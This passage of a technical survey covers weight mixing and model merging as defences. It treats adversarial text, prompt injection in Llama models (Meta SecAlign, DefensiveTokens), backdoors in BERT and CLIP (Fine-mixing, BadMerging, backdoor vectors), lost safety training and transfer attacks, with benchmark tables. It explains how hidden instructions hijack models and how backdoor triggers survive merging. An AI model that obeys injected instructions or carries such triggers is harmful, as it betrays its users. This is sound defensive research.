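With one known attack, choosing β for each input barely helps. With three, the equal mix loses 14 points of clean accuracy and almost 5 points on altered text, probably because each adapter's share shrinks as more are added. AdpMixup avoids this loss. On BERT, the equal mix also falls, to 68.9% on clean text, while AdpMixup stays at 83.6%.

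Adapters trained on one type of attack also help defend against the other. With adapters trained on character attacks, AdpMixup averaged 62.1% against the four word attacks, compared with 61.0% for the equal mix and 49.7% for the clean model.

However, the accuracies on altered text may overstate robustness. All five tasks have two possible answers, so the accuracy of the models trained only on altered text is close to chance on clean text. On the film reviews, such a model classified 51.1% of the original reviews correctly but 76.9% of those altered by the TextFooler attack. A model that classified reviews by their meaning should be more accurate on the originals. This one may have learned to recognise traces left by the attack, which would help little against attacks that leave different traces.

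### What an attacker gains from a variable ratio

AdpMixup gives the attacker some control over the defence, because the attacker writes the text that determines β. Attacks such as TextFooler stop changing words as soon as the classifier's answer changes. At that point, the clean model might give the wrong answer a probability of 55%. The entropy would then be 0.69, close to the maximum for two answers, and AdpMixup would correctly treat the input as suspicious. But if the attacker keeps changing words until the clean model is 99% sure of the wrong answer, the entropy falls to 0.06 and, with the range in the earlier example, the first score rises to 0.99.

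That alone raises β to about one half or more, so the protection is at best roughly that of the equal mix. If the attacker also makes the adversarial model's predictions uncertain, β approaches 1 and the defence has almost no effect. A fixed mix doesn't have this weakness, though an attacker can still search for text that fools it directly.

Nguyen and Le report no attack aimed at the ratio. A stronger test would let the attacker query the complete system, including the calculation of β, and search for changes that make its final answer wrong.

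Choosing β for every input also takes more computation. With three known attacks, the system runs the clean model and three adversarial ones to measure their entropies, then runs the mixed model, which makes five passes. An output ensemble of the same four models needs four. Nguyen and Le suggest a shortcut that uses all the adapters only when the clean adapter's score falls below a threshold. In a test where 15% of inputs were adversarial, the system used all the adapters for at most about 30% of inputs with a threshold of 0.4. The shortcut missed a quarter of the adversarial inputs and lowered overall accuracy from 88.3% to 85.6%.

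### Merging training methods in vision transformers

*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* introduces HyperAT, which merges several LoRA modules into one. All the modules defend against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, but they are trained with different methods (standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and DKL), which use different loss functions. The experiment therefore tests whether merging can combine the strengths of different training methods, but provides little evidence about combining defences against different types of attack.

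The modules train together through a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It generates the A and B matrices for every module and layer. Each batch of images trains the hypernetwork with one randomly chosen method, so what it learns from one method can affect the other modules. After training, HyperAT merges the modules with equal weights. A variant, HyperAT+, instead learns a separate mixing weight for each module in each layer by minimising the objective given earlier for this method. HyperAT+ makes only seven updates by default because performance tended to decline with more.

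The table compares these modules with ordinary LoRA adapters that trained independently, all for a ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Independent LoRA: clean (%) | Independent LoRA: robust (%) | HyperAT: clean (%) | HyperAT: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.87 | 47.25 | 87.11 | 49.15 |
| MART | 82.44 | 47.18 | 84.76 | 49.49 |
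| TRADES | 86.37 | 49.07 | 85.30 | 49.85 |
| DKL | 83.45 | 50.40 | 83.00 | 50.21 |
| All four, equal merge | 88.76 | 46.70 | 85.54 | 50.29 |
| All four, learned weights | – | – | 85.96 | 50.47 |

Merging four independently trained adapters gave lower robust accuracy than any one of them alone, but higher clean accuracy. The merge may have weakened the defence, because the average of four updates that point in different directions is shorter than each update, which leaves the network closer to its undefended weights. Cross terms could add to the problem if the merge averaged the adapters' A and B matrices separately.

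Merging HyperAT's modules avoided this loss but added little robustness. The merge with equal weights was 0.08 points more robust than the best single module, and learned weights raised the gain to 0.26 points, or about 26 of the 10,000 test images. The merged networks had 2.5 to 3 points more clean accuracy than that module. The average of clean accuracy and accuracy under three attacks was 0.4 points higher than the best module's with equal weights and 0.8 points higher with learned weights.

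The choice of methods mattered more than their number. Robust accuracy rose from 48.21% for two methods to 50.59% for five, but one pair, standard adversarial training and DKL, reached 50.38%, slightly above the 50.29% for all four. A single independent LoRA trained with DKL was about as robust as the learned merge and had half as many trainable parameters, although its clean accuracy was lower.

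### Prompt injection and an adjustable scale

Language models that read web pages or use software tools face an attack called prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it instead of the user's request. In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters to make Llama 3 models resist such attacks.

The method puts untrusted text in a separate part of the prompt. To create training examples, it takes a user's instruction with accompanying data and inserts an unrelated instruction before or after the data. The undefended model then writes one answer to the user's instruction and one to the inserted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took seven hours on eight graphics cards, with 19,157 examples and a LoRA scale of α = 8.

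Developers can lower α at test time to recover some of the original model's behaviour. The table gives utility (higher is better) at both ends of the line. For AlpacaEval2 and SEP, utility is the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of a reference model.

| Utility benchmark | Type of task | Items | α = 0 (%) | α = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 14,079 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
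| MMLU-Pro | Harder knowledge questions | 12,032 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 6,511 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| AlpacaEval2 | Following instructions | 805 | 44.2 | 44.7 |
| SEP | Following instructions | 9,160 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| AgentDojo | Using software tools | 97 | 59.8 | 84.5 |
| WASP | Using websites | 37 | 62.2 | 59.5 |

The next table gives attack success rates, where lower is better.

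| Security benchmark | Items | α = 0 (%) | α = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 208 | 95.7 | 0.5 |
| SEP | 9,160 | 99.7 | 4.0 |
| TaskTracker | 31,134 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 53.8 | 0.5 |
| AgentDojo | 949 | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| WASP, attacker's task completed | 84 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The full defence stops most of the attacks that succeed against the original model and reduces utility very little. The defended model completed one fewer of the 37 tasks on WASP and answered four fewer of the 198 questions correctly on GPQA Diamond. On AgentDojo, it completed 24 more tasks than the original, even though its training included no tool use.

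Chen and colleagues plot the results for values of α between 0 and 8 instead of listing them. Average attack success falls as α rises, while average utility changes little. In an earlier version of the work, which used a slightly different set of benchmarks, they found that bringing attack success below 5% was fairly easy but reducing it further hurt utility.

These averages weight each benchmark by its number of items, so they mostly reflect the largest benchmarks. Calculated from the tables' figures, average attack success falls from about 38% to 1%, and average utility from 74.7% to 74.2%. TaskTracker and SEP account for 95% of the security average. AgentDojo and WASP, where the model acts on a user's behalf and an injection could do real damage, make up only 0.3% of the utility average. The published figures give little reason to choose a scale below 8, but a developer building such an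 agent should measure intermediate scales on its own tasks.

On InjecAgent and AgentDojo, a reminder of the user's task placed after the untrusted text also helped defend against attacks. Without the reminder, the adapter still reduced attack success from 86.0% to 2.1% on InjecAgent and from 23.0% to 2.3% on AgentDojo.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked the models to rewrite sentences that were commands. The undefended model correctly paraphrased 19.8% of them and the defended model 78.9%, so the adapter had not simply taught the model to skip anything that looked like an instruction.

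The six security benchmarks use attacks prepared in advance, without searching for the wording most likely to fool the model being tested. Chen and colleagues suspected that attacks using such a search would succeed substantially more often.

DefensiveTokens, by contrast, can only be turned on or off. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) train five special tokens that a developer places before the prompt or leaves out, without changing the model's weights. On TaskTracker, the tokens reduced attack success to 0.24%, averaged over four smaller models. Against an attack that searched for effective wording, they reduced it only from 95.2% to 48.8%.

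### Two defences in one language model

Meta SecAlign does not cover jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its own rules. A developer who wants both kinds of protection could train a second LoRA adapter against jailbreaks and add the two products to the original weights:

W + w₁·D₁ + w₂·D₂

Here D₁ and D₂ are the full LoRA updates, including their scales, and w₁ and w₂ set how much of each to keep. The sum has no cross terms because each product BA is computed before the addition. As in task arithmetic, adding both defences at full strength is an extrapolation, and avoiding it requires weakening at least one of them.

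Separate results for a prompt-injection adapter and a jailbreak adapter would not predict how well a mix of the two works. In AdpMixup, the equal mix became less accurate with each added defence, even though all the defences dealt with altered words in the same classification tasks. A prompt-injection defence teaches the model to follow the user and ignore instructions in documents, while a jailbreak defence teaches it to refuse some of the user's own requests. A useful test would measure utility and the success of both kinds of attack at the same pair of mixing weights. It should also include documents with hidden instructions worded as jailbreaks, since an attacker can combine the two.

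## Mixing against backdoors and lost safety training: 2022 to 2026

Most of the attacks discussed so far change the model's input. Two other threats lie in the model's weights. One is a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. The other is lost safety training. Fine-tuning a language model on a new task, even with harmless data, can make it comply with harmful requests it had learned to refuse. In both cases, an earlier checkpoint without the fault often exists, and mixing its weights back in may repair the model.

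### Replacing suspect weights

Zhao and colleagues repaired backdoored image models using weights along a curve between two networks. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) instead use a trustworthy starting point, the original pretrained weights. They consider a user who has downloaded a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT from a stranger and suspects a backdoor. The user can get the original BERT from its official source, but has too few clean examples of the task to train a good model.

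Fine-mixing does not average the two models. It takes each weight at random from one or the other:

mixed weight = m·(suspect weight) + (1 − m)·(pre-trained weight), with m = 0 or 1

Fine-mixing takes a share ρ of its weights, those with m = 1, from the suspect model. If a weight is 0.8 in the suspect model and 0.2 in the original, averaging with a mixing weight of 0.25 gives 0.35. Fine-mixing with ρ = 0.25 gives 0.8 with probability 0.25 and 0.2 otherwise, so the expected value is also 0.35. The random mix lies further from the original BERT than the average does, though. At ρ = 0.2, its distance from BERT is about 45% of the suspect model's distance (the square root of 0.2), compared with 20% for an average with the same share.

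The user then fine-tunes the mixed network, typically on 64 clean examples. This step is essential because, in Zhang and colleagues' test, mixing alone at ρ of about 0.3 removed the backdoor but also much of the network's accuracy.

Many backdoors use a rare word as the trigger. A few clean examples are unlikely to contain it, so fine-tuning on them barely changes its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a step called embedding purification. It measures how far each word's embedding has moved from the original BERT, divides this by the logarithm of the word's normal frequency, and resets the embeddings of the 200 words with the highest scores. In one backdoored model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored less than 0.1. Against an attack that alters only the trigger's embedding, this step cut the attack's success rate from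 44.6% to 14.3%.

The table gives averages over seven backdoors for three tasks that involve judging whether a review is positive. Before any defence, every backdoor worked 100% of the time.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after Fine-mixing (%) | Attack success after fine-tuning alone (%) | Attack success after Fine-mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.70 | 89.53 | 100.0 | 16.64 |
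| IMDB | 93.28 | 91.56 | 99.99 | 17.92 |
| Amazon | 95.46 | 93.55 | 100.0 | 12.03 |

Fine-mixing removed most of the backdoor and lowered accuracy by about two points, while fine-tuning alone removed none of the backdoor. Some of the attacks that still succeeded were probably ordinary errors, since even a clean model misclassifies some reviews into the attacker's chosen class.

Fine-mixing did worse on QQP and QNLI, two tasks that compare pairs of sentences. With 64 examples, the most persistent backdoor still worked 88.7% of the time on QQP and 86.0% on QNLI. With 512 examples, these figures fell to 37.8% and 21.9%, and clean accuracy was 80.3% on both tasks. But a user with 512 examples could instead fine-tune the original BERT, which reached 77.2% and 75.2% accuracy and can't inherit the backdoor. Fine-mixing was three to five points more accurate than this, but the backdoor still worked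 some of the time.

A user can choose ρ without knowing the trigger. Zhang and colleagues raise ρ from zero until clean accuracy passes a threshold. They set this threshold two to three points below the clean accuracy of a fully trained model for reviews, and about ten points below it for sentence pairs. Values near 0.2 worked best. However, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on a full validation set. A user with only 64 examples could not apply the threshold as precisely, because an estimate from that many examples can easily be off by four points.

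They also tried keeping the weights that the stranger's fine-tuning had changed most. This was less secure than choosing weights at random, although it seems more sensible. When the attacker anticipated the purification step and kept the trigger's embedding close to its original value, the attack success rate on SST-2 was 59.5% after selective mixing and 21.9% after random mixing.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

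Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use ordinary weight averaging to counter the loss of safety training. They fine-tune a safety-trained model on a new task, then average its weights with the original's, giving the fine-tuned model a share of λ. Because they fine-tune with LoRA, lowering λ is equivalent to lowering the adapter's scale.

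They tested three models on up to four tasks and measured attack success as the share of harmful instructions for which a classifier judged the model's response unsafe. AdvBench contains 520 of these instructions and HEx-PHI contains 330. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. Before fine-tuning, attack success was 0% on AdvBench and 1.2% on HEx-PHI.

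| Task | Task score: aligned | Task score: fine-tuned | Task score: mix | AdvBench: fine-tuned (%) | AdvBench: mix (%) | HEx-PHI: fine-tuned (%) | HEx-PHI: mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 4.25 | 0.64 | 14.80 | 6.38 |
| Medical advice | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 30.06 | 0.32 | 38.85 | 4.06 |
| Programming | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 11.67 | 4.27 |
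| Using tools | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 3.45 | 2.44 |

Farn and colleagues report a reduction in attack success of up to 30%. This figure is in percentage points and comes from the medical task, where attack success fell by 29.7 points on AdvBench and 34.8 on HEx-PHI. Mixing removed 99% of the successful attacks on AdvBench and 90% on HEx-PHI. Fine-tuning on the other tasks had reduced safety much less, so there was less to recover. For the tool-using model, the improvement on AdvBench was less than one instruction out of 520.

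The medical score and attack success both rise with λ, but at different rates, and the best compromise was at a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6. If attack success on HEx-PHI grew in proportion to λ, it would be 20% to 24% in that range, but the mix in the table has an attack success rate of only 4.1% with the full medical score of 0.57. Mixing works well here because raising λ from 0 to about 0.5 adds most of the medical skill while increasing attack success only slightly.

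The four merging methods differed more in safety than in task performance. Linear mixing takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights, while SLERP follows an arc between them instead of a straight line. DARE randomly drops some of the fine-tuning changes and enlarges the rest, and Model Stock combines three fine-tuned copies with the aligned model. On the medical task, SLERP and DARE both scored 0.58 but left attack success on HEx-PHI at 24.3% and 23.4%. Model Stock cut it to 2.1%, with a score of 0.55. Farn and colleagues chose λ for linear mixing, SLERP and DARE by task score alone, which may have favoured mixes with too little of the aligned model.

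Two other models had lost less safety. Mixing lowered attack success on HEx-PHI from 9.8% to 1.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, below the aligned model's 5.9%, and from 7.0% to 4.6% for Gemma-2B-it. All the models are small by current standards, and the fine-tuning data was harmless. The benchmarks use fixed requests, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who searches for wording that gets past the restored refusals.

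### What averaging dilutes

Suppose a developer fine-tunes k copies of a checkpoint θ₀ and averages them equally. If Δᵢ is the change in copy i, the result is

θ₀ + (1/k)·(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)

Averaging k models shrinks a change found in only one of them to 1/k of its size. In an average of ten models, a backdoor found in only one keeps a tenth of its strength in the weights, and unfortunately the same is true of a defence.

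*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) shows a defence weakening in this way. It mixes instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from, which have had no safety training. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell and then levelled off near the base model's 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. Farn and colleagues also mixed a model with an earlier checkpoint, but in their experiment the earlier checkpoint was the safer one.

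The paper argues that such a mix is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That may be true of the models it tested, but it is not true in general, because a mix of two networks can have a higher loss than either. A company replacing its instruction-tuned model with the mix would in any case want to compare those two models.

### When changes reinforce or cancel one another

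The factor of 1/k assumes that the other copies' changes have no effect on the one in question. If all k changes have the same length and the cosine similarity between each pair is c, the average keeps

(1 + (k − 1)·c) / k

of each change along that change's own direction. For ten copies this is 10% when c is 0 and 64% when c is 0.6. When c is −1/9, the changes cancel completely.

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) studied how merging affects backdoors in CLIP image models. A backdoor vector is the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. Adding it to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from a backdoored model weakens the backdoor. The researchers merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, giving each a weight of 0.1, and compared two attacks whose triggers covered 1% of the image.

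| Attack | Trigger | Attack success, CIFAR-100 (%) | Attack success, ImageNet100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed pattern | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| BadMerging | Pattern fitted to the shared checkpoint | 27.3 | 84.0 |

Averaging diluted the BadNets backdoor until it no longer worked, because only one model's changes contained it. The BadMerging trigger exploits a weakness that CLIP already had before fine-tuning. The formula for the average does not multiply the shared checkpoint, θ₀, by 1/k, so averaging does not dilute its weaknesses. Such triggers still worked to some degree even when all the models in the mix were clean.

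Backdoors survived even better when the models had learned different tasks. In merges of six models, BadMerging succeeded on 34.9% of CIFAR-100 images when all six had trained on that dataset, and on 99.9% when only one had and the other five had trained on unrelated tasks. Pawlak and colleagues attribute this to unrelated tasks changing the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, which interferes less with the trigger.

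Adding a second backdoor vector can also raise the success of the first. The increase was large when the two differed only in the trigger's position or the random seed, and smaller when they had different target classes or tasks. The BadMerging vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for the BadNets vectors. Similarity does not fully predict the effect, because a cosine is the same in both directions, yet a BadNets vector strengthened BadMerging while the reverse did not happen.

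This overlap suggests a defence, which Pawlak and colleagues call injection backdoor vector subtraction. Without knowing the attacker's trigger or target, the defender trains a backdoor triggered by a plain white square and subtracts that backdoor's vector from the merged model. Subtraction at a strength of 0.5 reduced BadMerging's success rate from 27.3% to 11.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.0% to 50.7% on ImageNet100, and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.7 points. When the attacker had combined four backdoors beforehand, the success rate on ImageNet100 fell only from 99.9% to 99.1%. Pawlak and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline.

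Arora and colleagues had earlier found that merging could neutralise backdoors without further effort, which they called a free lunch. This appears to hold for backdoors that depend on one model's changes, but not for those that exploit the starting point the models share.

### Adversarial examples that carry over

The shared checkpoint also helps attackers who only alter the input. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a model they have to find a harmful change to an image, then submits the altered image to a different model whose weights they can't see. *Merge Now, Regret Later* (Gangwal and Sharma, 2025) tested this on CLIP models merged from seven specialists, each for a different image dataset. The attacker had either the public checkpoint or the specialist for the dataset under attack. This access is realistic when a company builds its system from downloaded models.

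The table shows their figures for one of the strongest attacks, averaged over the seven datasets. Attack success is the share of images whose altered version changes the model's answer. TIES-Merging removes conflicts between the specialists' changes before adding them, and AdaMerging learns the mixing weights.

| Model under attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Success of attacks made on the public checkpoint (%) | Success of attacks made on the specialist (%) |
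|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist itself | 92.7 | 50.4 | 97.6 |
| Plain average | 66.2 | 76.3 | 93.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.1 | 63.9 | 93.5 |
| TIES-Merging | 74.3 | 68.7 | 94.2 |
| AdaMerging | 79.1 | 64.7 | 94.9 |

Merging gives little protection against an attacker who has one of the specialist models used in the merge, because the attacks succeed almost as often on the merged model as on the specialist. Gangwal and Sharma divide the success rate on the merged models by the rate on the attacker's own model. They say the ratio exceeds 95% in ten of 14 cases, though their table shows nine. It ranges from 56% to 194% when the attacker has the public checkpoint, and from 95% to nearly 100% when the attacker has a specialist.

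They conclude that plain averaging is the most vulnerable method, but in these figures its disadvantage comes entirely from attacks made on the public checkpoint. Dilution is a likely reason, because averaging seven models leaves only a seventh of each specialist's change and keeps the network close to the checkpoint the attacker has. An extra step made the merged model's internal features more like the specialists'. As expected if dilution is the reason, this weakened attacks made on the public checkpoint and strengthened most of the stronger attacks made on the specialists.

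Gangwal and Sharma did not use adversarially trained models, so their experiment does not measure how well mixed defences resist transferred attacks. Their measure also counts any change of answer, including from one wrong class to another, which may exaggerate the harm to the least accurate models. The experiment still refutes the idea that merging by itself provides robustness.

### Merging with safety in view

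Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, evaluated several popular methods for merging language models and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise, so a single unsafe model could make the merged model unsafe. Methods that account only for skill do nothing to favour the weights of the safer model.

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* proposes generating synthetic data about safety and about the models' areas of expertise. The merging procedure uses both to set the models' proportions, so refusing harmful requests becomes one of the skills to preserve. Hammoud and colleagues report that the merged models do well on both safety and expertise. This method takes more preparation than Farn and colleagues' approach, which needs no safety data, but it can be used when there is no single safe ancestor to mix back in. How well it works must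 depend on whether the synthetic requests resemble the ones attackers send.

Later methods try to protect safety more selectively. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, SafeMERGE merges only some layers. *AlignMerge* (2025) limits how far the merged model can drift from a model chosen as a safety expert. In its examples, simple merging sometimes produced borderline answers that a toxicity classifier did not flag, even though measurements of the model's internals had moved away from the expert's. Models merged with *AlignMerge* stayed closer to the expert but did not copy its outright refusals to discuss topics such as protests.

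Checking each model before merging is not enough to rule out these problems. Models that are safe on their own can produce an unsafe merged model, as *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) found with nine language models and four merging algorithms. Accuracy on clean inputs may not reveal a backdoor either. When Pawlak and colleagues merged ten models, this accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points if one of the ten had the BadMerging backdoor. A developer has to test the merged model in the exact proportions that will be released, both for harmful answers and against every attack that the original models resist, and repeat the tests if the proportions change.
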